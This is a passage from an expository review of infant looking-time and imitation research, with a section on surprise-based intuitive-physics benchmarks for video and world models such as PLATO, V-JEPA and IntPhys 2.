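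The experimenters then put a yellow box behind the screen, where the baby could see it until the rising screen hid it. In the possible event, the screen swung through 120°, touched the box and came back. In the impossible event, it continued through the full 180° as if the box were not there, and when it returned, the box was in its old place. The experimenters did this by using a one-way mirror to switch the baby's view to an identical stage with no box. Each baby saw the two events alternately, up to three times each.

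The 21 babies, who averaged five months and 12 days old, looked longer at the impossible event. A baby who had forgotten the box should have looked longer at the possible event, because its shorter swing was new to her and she was already bored with the full one. Another 22 babies saw the same two swings with the box to one side, out of the screen's way, and showed no overall preference.

These control babies might just have been staring at the box. In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) removed the box from the control condition. She also tested younger babies and reported their looking times in seconds. The screen's shorter swing was 112°, except in the repeat experiment, where a lower toy let it reach 135°.

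| Babies | Number | Full 180° swing | Shorter swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4½ months, box behind screen | 12 | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4½ months, no box | 12 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ months, box, fast habituators | 9 | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½ months, box, slow habituators | 11 | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 3½ months, no box, fast habituators | 7 | 17.1 | 19.8 |
| 3½ months, no box, slow habituators | 12 | 20.3 | 18.3 |
| 3½ months, repeat with toy, fast habituators | 12 | 22.0 | 14.2 |
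| 3½ months, repeat with toy, slow habituators | 12 | 23.2 | 26.4 |

The 3½-month-olds as a group showed no preference. Baillargeon noticed only afterwards that those who had habituated within seven trials behaved like the older babies. A division made after seeing the data can easily pick out a chance pattern, but she divided a new group by the same rule and found the same difference. She could not tell whether the slow habituators lacked the expectation or were too tired and fussy to show it.

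### From longer looking to a belief about the box

A *violation-of-expectation* test compares the reaction to a possible event with the reaction to a matched impossible one. Researchers have since applied the same design to AI models, measuring prediction error instead of looking time. Babies look longer at what is new or surprising to them. In the rotating-screen experiment, they looked longer at the full swing when the box was in the screen's path, but not when there was no box or when it stood to one side. The raised screen hid the box in both the possible and impossible events, so something the babies retained about the box must have affected how they reacted to the screen. The natural explanation is that they believed the box was still there and expected one solid object to stop another.

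Researchers observe only how long babies look. They infer surprise from the looking times, and then infer the babies' belief from the surprise. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, object that nobody had measured the surprise independently, for example from babies' faces. They also found that babies who saw the impossible event from the start got used to it no more slowly than other babies got used to possible ones. They ask why the event, if it was surprising, did not surprise babies the first time they saw it.

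### Preferences for movement and for the familiar

Babies may look longer at the full swing just because they like to see more movement. In 1999 Susan Rivera and colleagues showed babies the screen without habituation, and the babies looked longer at the full swing whether or not there was a box. Baillargeon addressed this kind of explanation with a control condition, in which babies who saw no box looked equally long at both swings. A defender of the movement account could reply that habituation had made the full swing dull and so cancelled its appeal. But the babies who saw the box had been through the same habituation, so the full swing should have lost its appeal for them too.

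Bogartz and colleagues proposed that the babies may instead have preferred what was familiar. Babies often prefer to see an event again until they have finished taking it in, and only then prefer new things. If habituation ended too early for Baillargeon's babies, they may have looked longer at the impossible event because it repeated the familiar full swing.

To separate the explanations, Bogartz and colleagues treated looking time as a sum. Let L be a baby's general level of looking. The effect S is added if the screen's swing differs from the one she got used to and subtracted if it is the same. B does the same for the presence of the box, and P is added for an impossible event and subtracted for a possible one. After habituation to the full swing with no box, the predicted times are:

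impossible event: L − S + B + P

possible event: L + S + B − P

Babies' looking time at the impossible event minus their looking time at the possible event is 2P − 2S, where P is positive if impossibility attracts them and S is negative if they prefer the familiar swing. They may therefore look longer at the impossible event for either reason, and Baillargeon and colleagues' 1985 test events alone cannot distinguish the two.

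In their first experiment, Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 babies to one of three events and then tested each baby on four events, including a short swing with no box. Whether an event was impossible had no detectable effect on looking time. The 12 babies who had gone through Baillargeon's sequence looked at the impossible event for 13.9 seconds on average and at the possible one for 18.7 seconds, the reverse of her result, though the difference was not statistically significant.

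Bogartz and colleagues then sorted these babies by whether they preferred the old swing or the new one. The five who preferred the old swing showed the original effect. This is weak evidence, because babies sorted by how long they looked at full swings will almost inevitably differ in how long they look at the full swing with the box.

The second experiment was more persuasive because the experimenters varied how familiar the babies were with the swing. They showed 52 babies a swing with no box either three or seven times. After three showings of the full swing, babies looked longer at the impossible event, and after seven they looked longer at the possible one. Two other studies had similar results. Cara Cashon and Leslie Cohen tested eight-month-olds and found that impossibility made no difference and that well-habituated babies preferred what was new. Thomas Schilling, one of Bogartz's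 co-authors, reproduced the original effect, but when he familiarised babies with the shorter swing, they looked longer at the possible event.

Familiarity can therefore produce the pattern that Baillargeon found, but this does not establish that it caused the pattern in her experiments. In her control group, without a box, both events are possible and the model predicts a difference of −2S. If the two groups had the same S, subtracting this from the difference with the box leaves 2P. In Baillargeon's data for 4½-month-olds, that is 11.5 − (−1.1) = 12.6 seconds, so P is about 6.3 seconds, a large effect of impossibility by the critics' own equation. The same calculation for the 12 babies in Bogartz and colleagues' first experiment gives (−4.8) − (−3.2) = −1.6 seconds, so P is about −0.8 seconds.

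The two laboratories therefore disagree about the data as well as its interpretation. Baillargeon's estimate compares two groups of 12, and Bogartz and colleagues could say that her group with the box happened to contain more babies who preferred familiar events. Their own second experiment makes this less likely, because her babies typically had six or seven habituation trials, close to the number that produced a preference for new ones in that experiment. But her babies were a month younger and may have needed more trials. Baillargeon also answered the familiarity account in general by removing the habituation phase. In experiments at her laboratory, four-month-olds who saw only test events still looked longer when a wide object became completely hidden behind a narrow screen.

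### Whether perception is enough

The developmental psychologist Marshall Haith argued in 1998 that his colleagues were too quick to credit babies with reasoning when perception might explain their behaviour. A sensory impression of the box could persist for a few seconds after the screen hides it. A screen that sweeps through this impression might look odd even to a baby who does not know the box still exists. In the 1987 experiment, the box was out of sight for only about eight seconds at a time.

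A longer delay can test whether infants are relying on a lingering sensory impression. Baillargeon's laboratory, working with the psychologist Yuko Munakata, had five-month-olds wait three or four minutes between seeing an object and seeing the events in which it was hidden. The babies never saw this object and the moving one at the same time, so they could not have worked out the result while both were in view. They still looked longer when the moving object behaved as if the hidden one were not there. The delay makes a sensory impression an unlikely explanation, but the babies could have been relying on a memory of where the object had been.

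Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore relied on such a memory in their own account, which Bogartz and colleagues quote. The baby remembers a box in a certain place, and when the screen lies flat there she notices that the box is missing. This requires her to compare the present scene with a past one, but not to believe that the box existed while it was hidden. The control without a box does not rule out this explanation, because a baby who has seen no box cannot notice that it is missing.

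Baillargeon's *Young infants' reasoning about the physical and spatial properties of a hidden object*, also from 1987, makes this explanation less plausible. In judging where the screen should stop, seven-month-olds took account of the hidden object's height and of whether it was soft enough for the screen to squash. A baby who only noticed that something was missing would have no reason to react differently to a soft object and a hard one.

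Evidence from infant arithmetic is more contested. In Karen Wynn's experiment, five-month-olds saw a doll on a stage, a screen went up to hide it, and a hand added a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, they looked longer at one doll than at two. When the hand instead took one doll away from two, they looked longer at two dolls than at one. Bogartz and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who denies that babies represent hidden objects has to explain these results. Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks proposed that babies prefer to look at what is familiar, which would produce the same looking times because the wrong number is the number they saw at the start. Carey (2002), in *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants*, calls this explanation plausible but says that Cohen and Marks are far from showing that it fits all the existing data. She also lists several independent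 laboratories that repeated or extended Wynn's experiment. Repeating the experiment cannot by itself settle whether familiarity is the cause, because the effect of a familiarity preference would also be repeatable.

### Representations that come in degrees

If five-month-olds know where a hidden object is, we need to explain why they fail to search for it. One explanation is that they cannot yet combine the actions needed to retrieve it. In 1997, Munakata and colleagues reported evidence against this. They taught seven-month-olds to pull a towel to bring a toy within reach, and the babies then did this more readily when the toy was behind a transparent screen than when it was behind an opaque one. The action was the same in both cases, so something about the toy being hidden must have made the task harder.

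Munakata and colleagues proposed that a representation of a hidden object can be strong or weak. They trained a small neural network to predict what would appear next in sequences where a screen passed in front of a ball. With training, the internal pattern of activity that carried information about the ball persisted better while the ball was hidden. The part of the network that controlled "looking" could use a weak pattern, but the part that controlled "reaching" had learned more slowly and needed a stronger one.

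Suppose, with invented numbers, that a baby's representation of a toy has strength 0.5, and that it takes 0.3 to affect her looking and 0.7 to make her reach. An observer who uses a looking test concludes that she represents the toy, while one who uses Piaget's reaching test concludes that she doesn't. The observers agree about everything going on in the baby, and whether she represents the toy has no answer until they specify a use she might make of the information. This is awkward for Dennett's reading, which requires a belief to predict behaviour across a wide range of circumstances. A realist such as Fodor can more easily accommodate it by accepting that the inner state exists, but he then has to allow that it plays only part of the role that a belief plays in an adult.

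The A-not-B error fits this account well. A fading memory of the toy at B competes with a habit of reaching to A, and the longer the delay, the more often babies reach to A. But the account could be used to explain any result after the fact, by saying that the failed task needed a stronger representation, so it has to be tested on predictions made in advance. Some of these have succeeded. Jeanne Shinskey and Munakata reasoned that babies should have stronger representations of objects they know well. In 2005 they found that seven-month-olds searched more for familiar toys than for new ones when the toys were hidden, even though they preferred to reach for new toys when they could see them. However, the experiment with the delay of several minutes counts against the idea that early representations are always weak and short-lived.

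Strength can't be the whole explanation, because older children have a similar problem. In an experiment by Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues, four-month-olds looked longer when an object that had fallen behind a screen turned up beneath a solid shelf instead of on top of it. Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000), in *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, made this a search game for two-year-olds. The children failed to use the shelf to work out where to look, although two-year-olds can easily reach for hidden toys and remember where they are. One difference between the tasks is that the infants only have to react to a result they can see, while the two-year-olds have to predict it, which may be much harder.

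### Recent arguments about the method

A 2015 study by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson partly addresses the complaint that nobody had measured surprise independently. They reported that eleven-month-olds who had seen a toy apparently pass through a wall tended to bang it afterwards, while those who had seen a toy apparently float in mid-air tended to drop it. A general preference for familiar or lively events would not explain why the babies chose the action that tests the violation they had seen. But these babies were twice as old as those in the original experiment, so the result does not show what younger ones expect.

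Francesco Margoni, Luca Surian and Baillargeon published a long defence of the looking-time method in *Psychological Review* in 2024. They argue from looking-time results and measurements of brain activity that longer looking often does reflect a conflict with what the baby expected, and that babies respond by revising their picture of the world. Markus Paulus had argued in 2022 that infant psychology should stop relying on the method, because different processes can lengthen looking and some prominent findings have been hard to repeat. In related research on infants' understanding of other people's beliefs, Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues (2018) accused Baillargeon and two co-authors of underestimating a replication crisis.

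No multi-laboratory project appears to have repeated the rotating-screen experiment. ManyBabies, a consortium that runs such projects, has repeated a study of whether infants prefer helpers to hinderers, and has designed another on when babies switch from preferring the familiar to preferring the new. The second study could help test Bogartz and colleagues' explanation by measuring how many trials babies of a given age need before they stop preferring the familiar. Researchers could then check whether the babies in the 1985 and 1987 experiments had seen that many.

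### Which claims the looking data support

The evidence is strongest for state representations. In *Reply to Baillargeon, Aslin, and Munakata*, Bogartz, Cashon and colleagues (2000) accept that Piaget went too far in denying young infants any representations, but dispute what infants represent about hidden objects. The rotating-screen experiments alone would be a poor basis for a conclusion because their results conflict. The experiments with long delays, with soft and hard objects, and without habituation do not share their main weakness. Together, these make it likely that babies retain information about hidden objects in their first six months or soon after. Reaching experiments provide some support that does not depend on looking times. In 1986 Bruce Hood and Peter Willatts showed five-month-olds an object on one side, held the infants' hands until the lights were off, and found that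 the infants then reached more often to that side.

The evidence for a transition model is weaker. A baby who expects the screen to stop at the box, or later if the box is soft, has some information about how one event leads to another. But she is watching events that other people cause, and her looking times don't show that she could predict the effects of her own actions. Infants also seem to learn about different kinds of event separately, according to evidence reviewed in *Infants' reasoning about hidden objects* (Baillargeon, 2004). At about four and a half months they look longer if a tall object disappears completely behind a short screen, but they don't look longer if it disappears into an equally short container until about seven and a half months. A general model of solid objects would cover both cases at once.

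None of these experiments tests whether babies can answer counterfactual questions. Aguiar and Baillargeon (2002) came closest in *Developments in young infants' reasoning about occluded objects*. They concluded that very young infants sometimes make sense of an apparently impossible event by supposing there is a second object behind the screen. If that is right, the babies inferred a hidden condition from what they saw, which is also the first step in working out what would have happened otherwise. It would also make looking times harder to interpret, because a baby who has explained the event has no reason to look longer. A test of counterfactual reasoning would have to find out what the baby thinks the screen would have done on that same occasion if the box had not been there, and looking times for the events she actually saw do not show this.

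## Surprise tests of physical understanding in AI models

Psychologists have to infer a baby's surprise from how long she looks, but researchers can calculate the surprise of a video model, a neural network that learns to predict missing parts of videos. "Surprise" here means the size of the model's prediction error and implies nothing about feelings. The researchers show the model the start of a video, have it predict what comes next, and measure how far the prediction is from the real continuation. As in the infant experiments, they compare a possible event with a matched impossible one. The model gets the pair right if its error is larger for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

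### Calculating surprise

Some models predict the pixels of the coming frames. Others predict *features*, the numbers in which a network summarises an image, which can leave out unpredictable detail. If p_i are the N predicted numbers and a_i the actual ones, a common measure of surprise at time t is the average gap between them:

S_t = (1/N) Σ |p_i − a_i|

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and the screen then drops. In the possible video the ball is still there, and in the impossible one it has vanished. With invented numbers, the surprise might be:

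| Moment | Possible video | Impossible video |
|---|---|---|
| Ball enters | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Ball rolls | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Ball is hidden | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Screen drops | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.545 | 0.575 |

The model gets this pair right because its average error is 0.03 higher for the impossible video. Its error is high in both videos when the ball enters, because it could not predict the ball from the earlier frames. A possible video in which several balls rolled in could easily have an average error of 0.60, so an average means little without a matched video for comparison. Differences in real tests can be even smaller. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) found an average difference of 0.008 in one test of object permanence, where the errors were about 0.57.

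The model in the example may simply be worse at predicting an empty floor than a ball. Test designers therefore add a second pair in which no ball rolls in, so that the empty floor is the possible ending and a ball is the impossible one. A model that is only worse at predicting empty floors gets the first pair right and the second wrong, so it scores 50%.

Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) matched their videos even more closely in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*. They made two possible videos that share a frame in the middle, then swapped the endings at that frame to get two impossible ones. Every frame and every pair of neighbouring frames occurs equally often in the possible and impossible videos, so a model that remembered only the current frame would make the same total error on both pairs. To tell the pairs apart, a model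 has to carry information past the shared frame. Success is therefore evidence that the model's state representation includes more than the current frame.

### PLATO and V-JEPA

Piloto and colleagues' model, PLATO, learned from 300,000 short simulated videos, about 52 days' worth, in which objects rolled, collided, fell and went behind curtains. The training videos never showed the specific events in the tests. PLATO got 89% of tests right on continuity (objects don't jump from place to place), 73% on inertia, 72% on solidity, 68% on object persistence and 66% on objects keeping properties such as their shape. A comparison network that summarised the whole scene without dividing it into objects scored about 70% on continuity and inertia and about 50% on the rest.

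The researchers gave PLATO a good deal of help by specifying which pixels belonged to each object and which objects were the same from one frame to the next. This help was not enough without training, since PLATO showed no effect before it was trained. Without retraining, PLATO also did well on another group's simulation of Baillargeon's rotating screen, scoring 79% and 97% on two versions.

V-JEPA, a model from Meta, gets no information about objects. It learns from ordinary videos by predicting the features, not the pixels, of hidden parts. Garrido and colleagues tested it on three sets of matched videos. It got 98% of pairs right on IntPhys, a simulated benchmark that covers object permanence, continuity and constancy of shape. It scored 66% on GRASP, which covers more concepts, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses filmed scenes. Untrained networks with the same design scored 51–52% on IntPhys,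 so V-JEPA's success on that benchmark came from training. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can learn intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects, contrary to what some psychologists have supposed.

The results for individual concepts are more mixed. V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks on solidity or collisions, and the rotating-screen test depends on solidity. The researchers chose how much of each video the model saw before predicting, and for GRASP and InfLevel they reported results from the best setting for each concept. They did this to find out whether the model had the necessary information at all. V-JEPA remained above chance when they used one setting throughout.

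V-JEPA also appeared to match people on IntPhys. When it rated videos one at a time, it gave a possible video a higher surprise score than an impossible one 19% of the time for object permanence, 22% for shape and 30% for continuity. People recruited online had error rates of 24%, 26% and 38%. But when the impossible event took place behind a screen, V-JEPA's error rate on continuity rose to 44%, close to guessing, and people's rose to 47%. Such poor human scores suggest the videos were hard to judge, which makes matching people less impressive.

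### IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a harder benchmark from the same company, gave a very different result. It contains 1,416 realistic videos, most with complex lighting and many with a moving camera. Each tests one of four concepts: permanence, constancy of shape and structure, continuity, and solidity. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The researchers have not published the answers to the held-out set.

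| | Output | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Features | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Features | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | Compressed images | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | Text | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People | – | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

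Some of the models' small lead over chance is probably luck. For the main set, Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. They ran the models only once on the held-out set, where V-JEPA 2's score amounts to 97 correct pairs out of 172. Random guessing would score at least that high about 5% of the time.

Cosmos's score of 85% on the older benchmark also weakens one of Garrido and colleagues' claims. They had found that VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than an untrained network, and suggested that V-JEPA succeeded mainly because it predicts learned features. But Cosmos predicts a compressed form of the image designed for generating video.

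Limited memory may explain the drop on IntPhys 2. The videos last about ten seconds and hide objects for longer than earlier tests did, while V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds at a time. A model can't show surprise that a ball has vanished if the frames showing the ball are no longer in its input. This would be a failure of performance, and weak evidence about whether the model could handle a briefly hidden object. But V-JEPA's success on IntPhys may also have depended on something about that test's simple scenes. The two feature-predicting models scored only 52% and 54% on the subset of IntPhys 2 with the simplest scenery, so complicated backgrounds don't fully explain the drop.

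Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras on the heads of three young children, to give it something closer to a baby's experience. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, and three other models, including V-JEPA 2, scored between 52% and 54%. Because every model scored close to chance, the comparison can't show which kind of video is better to learn from. Bordes and colleagues had reported 57.5% for V-JEPA 2, which shows that its score depends on the test settings.

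These scores are for models released by mid-2025, so they do not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. The 2026 studies discussed below mostly examine what a surprise score measures and do not set new records on IntPhys 2.

### Old rivals and new ones

Several of the explanations that critics proposed for the infant results do not apply to these tests. A network does not get tired or fussy, and here it does not learn from one video to the next, so there is no habituation phase to end too early. The matched sets of four videos control for a general preference for movement in the same way as they control for empty floors. But the results could have other explanations, because a prediction can go wrong for reasons unrelated to physics.

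A model's prediction error may come from a part of the picture that doesn't show the violation. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible in several sets of videos, including Piloto and colleagues', and recalculated the error for those places alone. The V-JEPA model trained on children's head-camera video scored about 80% on continuity when they averaged the error over the whole picture, but 54% when they counted only the error at the violation, so most of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture. A larger V-JEPA model's score rose from 68% to 73%, which is much better evidence that it responded to the impossible event.

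Xu and Cai also report that the two methods disagreed on 28.7% of 150 pairs for a third model, which they had trained on similar head-camera video. This figure is less informative than it looks because the version of the model they used did no better than guessing by either method, getting 66 pairs right by the first and 71 by the second.

Small differences in how a computer renders or compresses two videos can also affect the error. Bordes and colleagues checked for this by making three versions of some scenes that differed only in details such as drifting clouds and compression. They found that models could be very sensitive to differences people don't notice. In the examples Su and colleagues inspected, the models' surprise rose and fell almost identically in the possible and impossible videos, so a little noise could determine which video scored as more surprising.

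Another problem is that some impossible events are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to physics. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), a world model showed more surprise when an object suddenly jumped to a random place than when the video continued normally. A model that predicted little change from one frame to the next would do the same. The paper includes sudden colour changes as a comparison but does not use Piloto and colleagues' swapped endings, which rule this explanation out.

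Untrained networks can reveal such shortcuts because they have learned nothing about physics. They scored 58% on GRASP's tests of whether models expect unsupported objects to fall. Garrido and colleagues also relabelled part of InfLevel so that models no longer needed to remember an earlier clip, and the untrained networks improved along with the trained ones. The new labels had evidently made some pairs solvable without knowledge of physics.

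Finally, a model might have seen clips similar to the test clips in training. In early, informal work, Piloto and colleagues noticed that PLATO's advantage over the networks without objects shrank considerably when the training videos closely resembled the tests. Success on familiar kinds of event may therefore reveal little about how a model represents them. This matters less for V-JEPA, which learned from natural video and succeeded on simulated scenes, than for commercial models whose training data are secret.

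### Asking models about stability and cause

Multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, can answer questions about a scene directly. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on tasks from experiments with people. The models, which included GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old. GPT-4V did slightly better than chance when asked whether block towers in 100 photographs were stable, while people were right only 66% of the time.

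The other tasks were about changes to the scene. One picture showed a pile of blocks, and the model had to predict how many would fall if somebody removed a particular block. This is a question about an intervention, and GPT-4V's answers were nearly as accurate as people's. Another picture showed the paths of two colliding balls, and the question was whether ball B would have gone through a gate if ball A had not been there. GPT-4V rated this counterfactual 100 out of 100 in every case.

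Fuyu, a much smaller model, gave the ratings closest to people's on the counterfactual question. But when Schulze Buschoff and colleagues asked for the background colour of the same pictures, Fuyu always answered "pink", the colour of the gate mentioned in the question, though the background was white. Its modest agreement with people is therefore poor evidence that it worked out where the ball would have gone. Most of the models also failed to read the balls' direction from the arrows in the pictures. A model that can't identify which way a ball is moving will fail the counterfactual question even if it can reason correctly about collisions.

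### Watching events and changing them

A model that passes every surprise test, with all the controls in place, has learned that certain events follow others, even when it has to remember objects that are out of sight. This requires some information about how a scene changes over time, beyond a list of familiar images. But the model could pass without any information about causes.

For example, a video model trained only on footage in which nobody touched a barometer would probably show surprise if somebody pushed the needle down and no storm came, even though this is physically possible. A model that represented air pressure as the cause of the storm would not be surprised. The benchmarks above do not distinguish between these two kinds of model, because their impossible events break both the laws of physics and the regularities in ordinary video. V-JEPA has no input for actions, and Garrido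 and colleagues acknowledge that it predicts only as an observer.

In their survey of world models, *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, Chen and Zhu (2026) argue that realistic video is similarly poor evidence of causal understanding, since a clip may look convincing even if a glass shatters before anything hits it. To test whether a model has information about interventions, researchers have to change an action and compare the predicted effect with the real one.

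Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose a measure that does this. They run a simulated robot twice from the same starting state, with a slightly different action the second time. If Δ is the real difference between the two outcomes and Δ̂ is the difference the model predicts, the error is

AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖.

In an invented example, a push moves a cube 10 cm and a slightly harder push moves it 12 cm, so Δ is 2 cm. One model predicts 10 cm for both pushes. Its predictions are nearly right, but its AP is 1 because it predicts that the extra force has no effect. Another model predicts 15 cm and 17 cm. Both predictions are 5 cm too high, but its AP is 0 because it predicts the effect of the extra force exactly.

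The researchers applied the measure to TD-MPC2, an existing world model for controlling robots, in two simulated tasks, pushing a cube and inserting a peg. They retrained only the part that predicts the next state, producing two versions with 100,000 steps of experience each. One learned from an expert's successful attempts, and the other from similar attempts with random variation added to the expert's actions. The two versions predicted the state about equally well, but the one trained with random variation was better at predicting the effect of a changed action, by about 16% in the cube task and 48% in the peg task.

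This is probably because experts do much the same thing in the same situation, so a model trained only on their actions gets few examples of what a different action would have done. Random variation supplies these examples, much as a randomised trial does in medicine. But random or varied actions are not enough by themselves. A third version, trained on movements spread evenly over the workspace, did worst on both measures, probably because too little of its training data was relevant to the tasks.

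Gaggar and colleagues' study is small and covers a robot controller, so the same differences may not appear in large video generators. Their method also requires a simulator that they can reset to exactly the same state, which is rarely possible with a real robot. If the simulator involves no chance, they can also use the second run to answer a counterfactual question. They could not do this with a second push on a real table.

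## Imitation experiments with infants and children

The babies in the looking-time experiments, like most of the video models, only observed events. In an imitation experiment, a child watches somebody act and can then act herself. What she copies and leaves out may show what she thinks the action achieves. But psychologists still disagree about whether the youngest babies copy anything at all.

### Matching a face one has never seen

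Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported in 1977 that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues, opened their mouths, pushed out their lips or moved their fingers. In their second experiment, the babies watched with dummies in their mouths, so they could not respond until the adult had stopped. They then had two and a half minutes to respond.

The claim was surprising because a baby can compare her hand with an adult's by sight, but she cannot see her own face. To copy a tongue movement, she has to match something she sees to something she can only feel. Meltzoff and Moore proposed that she represents the adult's act in a form that isn't tied to any one sense, works out which part of her body corresponds to the adult's, and moves it until her act matches. In their account, her earlier, aimless movements have taught her which muscle movements lead to which positions.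 If this is right, newborns have a state representation of another person's face that they can compare with their own, and a small transition model of what their muscles do.

### Why one gesture is not enough

A baby who sticks out her tongue when she sees an adult do it may only be excited, rather than imitating. *Neonatal Imitation* (Vincini, Jhang and colleagues, 2017) describes Susan Jones's finding that flashing lights, dangling toys and classical music all made young infants stick out their tongues more. Showing that babies stick out their tongues more at a moving tongue than at a still face is therefore not enough to establish imitation.

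Meltzoff and Moore dealt with this by comparing gestures with one another. Suppose a moving tongue excites babies more than an opening mouth does, and excited babies do more of everything. The table gives invented numbers of movements per minute for this case.

| | Baby sees a tongue | Baby sees a mouth open |
|---|---|---|
| Tongue protrusions, on either explanation | 6 | 4 |
| Mouth openings, if babies imitate | 2 | 3 |
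| Mouth openings, if babies are only excited | 3 | 2 |

Only the mouth openings distinguish the two explanations, because the tongue protrusions fit both. The test therefore has to show a matching increase for at least two gestures.

Jones suggested a version of the excitement account that could pass even this test. If excitement produces only tongue movements, a baby who has just seen a tongue will move her own so much that she opens her mouth less often. She will then open her mouth more after seeing a mouth open than after seeing a tongue, as if she were imitating. But on this account she should open it no more after seeing a mouth open than after seeing a still face or a turning head, so adding those comparisons distinguishes the explanations again.

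Imitation in this statistical sense may not look like imitation to an onlooker. In a 1994 experiment by Meltzoff and Moore, babies who saw a mouth open stuck out their tongues more than twice as often as they opened their mouths. The evidence of imitation was that their mouths stayed open longer than in the other conditions.

Several reviews have concluded that babies reliably match only one gesture, sticking out the tongue. They include reviews by Moshe Anisfeld in the 1990s, Elizabeth Ray and Cecilia Heyes in 2011, and Lodder, Rotteveel and van Elk in *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* (2014). Ray and Heyes think that children learn to imitate later, by associating what they see with what they do. Parents may help by copying their babies, which shows a baby what her own expression looks like. *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* (Michon, Zamorano-Abramson and Aboitiz,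 2022) describes Keven and Akins's proposal that the tongue and mouth movements are part of the development of breathing and swallowing. Fetuses already make these movements at about 28 weeks, when they have nobody to copy, and babies stop making them at around three months.

### Ten controls instead of one

Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, compared many more gestures. They recruited 106 babies and showed them eleven demonstrations at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. The demonstrations were four silent facial gestures, two hand movements, three sounds and two object movements (a spoon coming out of a tube and a box opening).

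The babies stuck out their tongues more after seeing a tongue protrusion than after seven of the other demonstrations, but not significantly more than after an opening mouth, a happy face or a sad face. The researchers counted eight other gestures, and none of these was more common after its own demonstration than after every other demonstration either.

The result depended on the choice of control. When Oostenbroek and colleagues compared tongue protrusion only with mouth opening, as many earlier researchers had, the babies appeared to imitate it at one week and at nine weeks. When they compared it only with a happy face, the babies did not appear to imitate it at any age.

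Meltzoff, Murray and eleven colleagues (2018) reanalysed the data in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*. They compared how much babies stuck out their tongues after seeing that gesture with the average after the ten other demonstrations. The babies did it more after seeing the gesture at all four ages, by between 0.24 and 0.40 standard deviations. The researchers also objected to requiring that babies make a gesture more after seeing it than after every control, because a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it in about two comparisons out of ten. Of the 40 comparisons for sticking out the tongue, 39 went in the direction expected if babies imitate.

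The objection is fair, but the average obscures the most important comparison, which is with other silent moving faces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that babies stick out their tongues 0.6 times per trial at any silent moving face and 0.4 times at anything else. If three of the ten controls are silent moving faces, the average for the controls is (3 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.4)/10 = 0.46. The rate for the tongue demonstration is 0.14 higher, even though the tongue itself made no difference. The 39 comparisons are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all ten at a given age use the same score for the tongue demonstration. If that score is high by chance, it skews all ten in the same direction.

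Still, a general response to moving faces does not explain all the results. Babies stuck out their tongues less when the adult made sounds, even though her face moved then too. However, the newborns in *Mouth Movements as Possible Cues of Social Interest at Birth* moved their mouths more in response to a talking face than to a silent one.

Meltzoff and colleagues also argue that the babies failed in performance and not in competence. They list eleven faults in the design, some of which could have hidden a real ability. Newborns can't pronounce "ee", so they couldn't have copied it. The researchers tested some babies who were drowsy. The adult performed each gesture for at most 30 seconds. In Anisfeld's 1991 review, every study with at least 60 seconds of demonstration had found imitation, compared with 31% of those with 40 seconds or less.

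The Australian team originally wanted to know whether babies who imitate more become more socially skilled. *Individual differences in neonatal “imitation” fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) reports that they do not. This is only weak evidence against imitation, because a baby's tongue response at one age barely predicted the same baby's response at the next, and a score that unstable is unlikely to predict anything else.

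### A positive result and a divided literature

*Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* (Nagy, Pilling and colleagues, 2019) provides the best recent evidence for imitation. The researchers tested 42 newborns, none more than three days old. An adult stuck out her tongue, tilted her head while looking up, or held up two or three fingers. Coders checked the recordings frame by frame, and the researchers report that the babies matched all three kinds of gesture. Later in each response, the babies also made fewer movements that were similar but wrong. General excitement can't easily explain why the babies' movements matched the particular gesture they saw. Nagy and colleagues add that most studies with negative results had tested babies who were more than a week old.

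Their procedure was looser than Oostenbroek's. The experimenter showed the next gesture once the baby had made some response, and waited about 30 seconds if the baby turned away or fussed. This flexibility is more likely to reveal an ability that is real but fragile. It also makes it easier for the experimenter to influence the outcome unintentionally, as Hans's questioners did, so it matters whether other laboratories can replicate the result.

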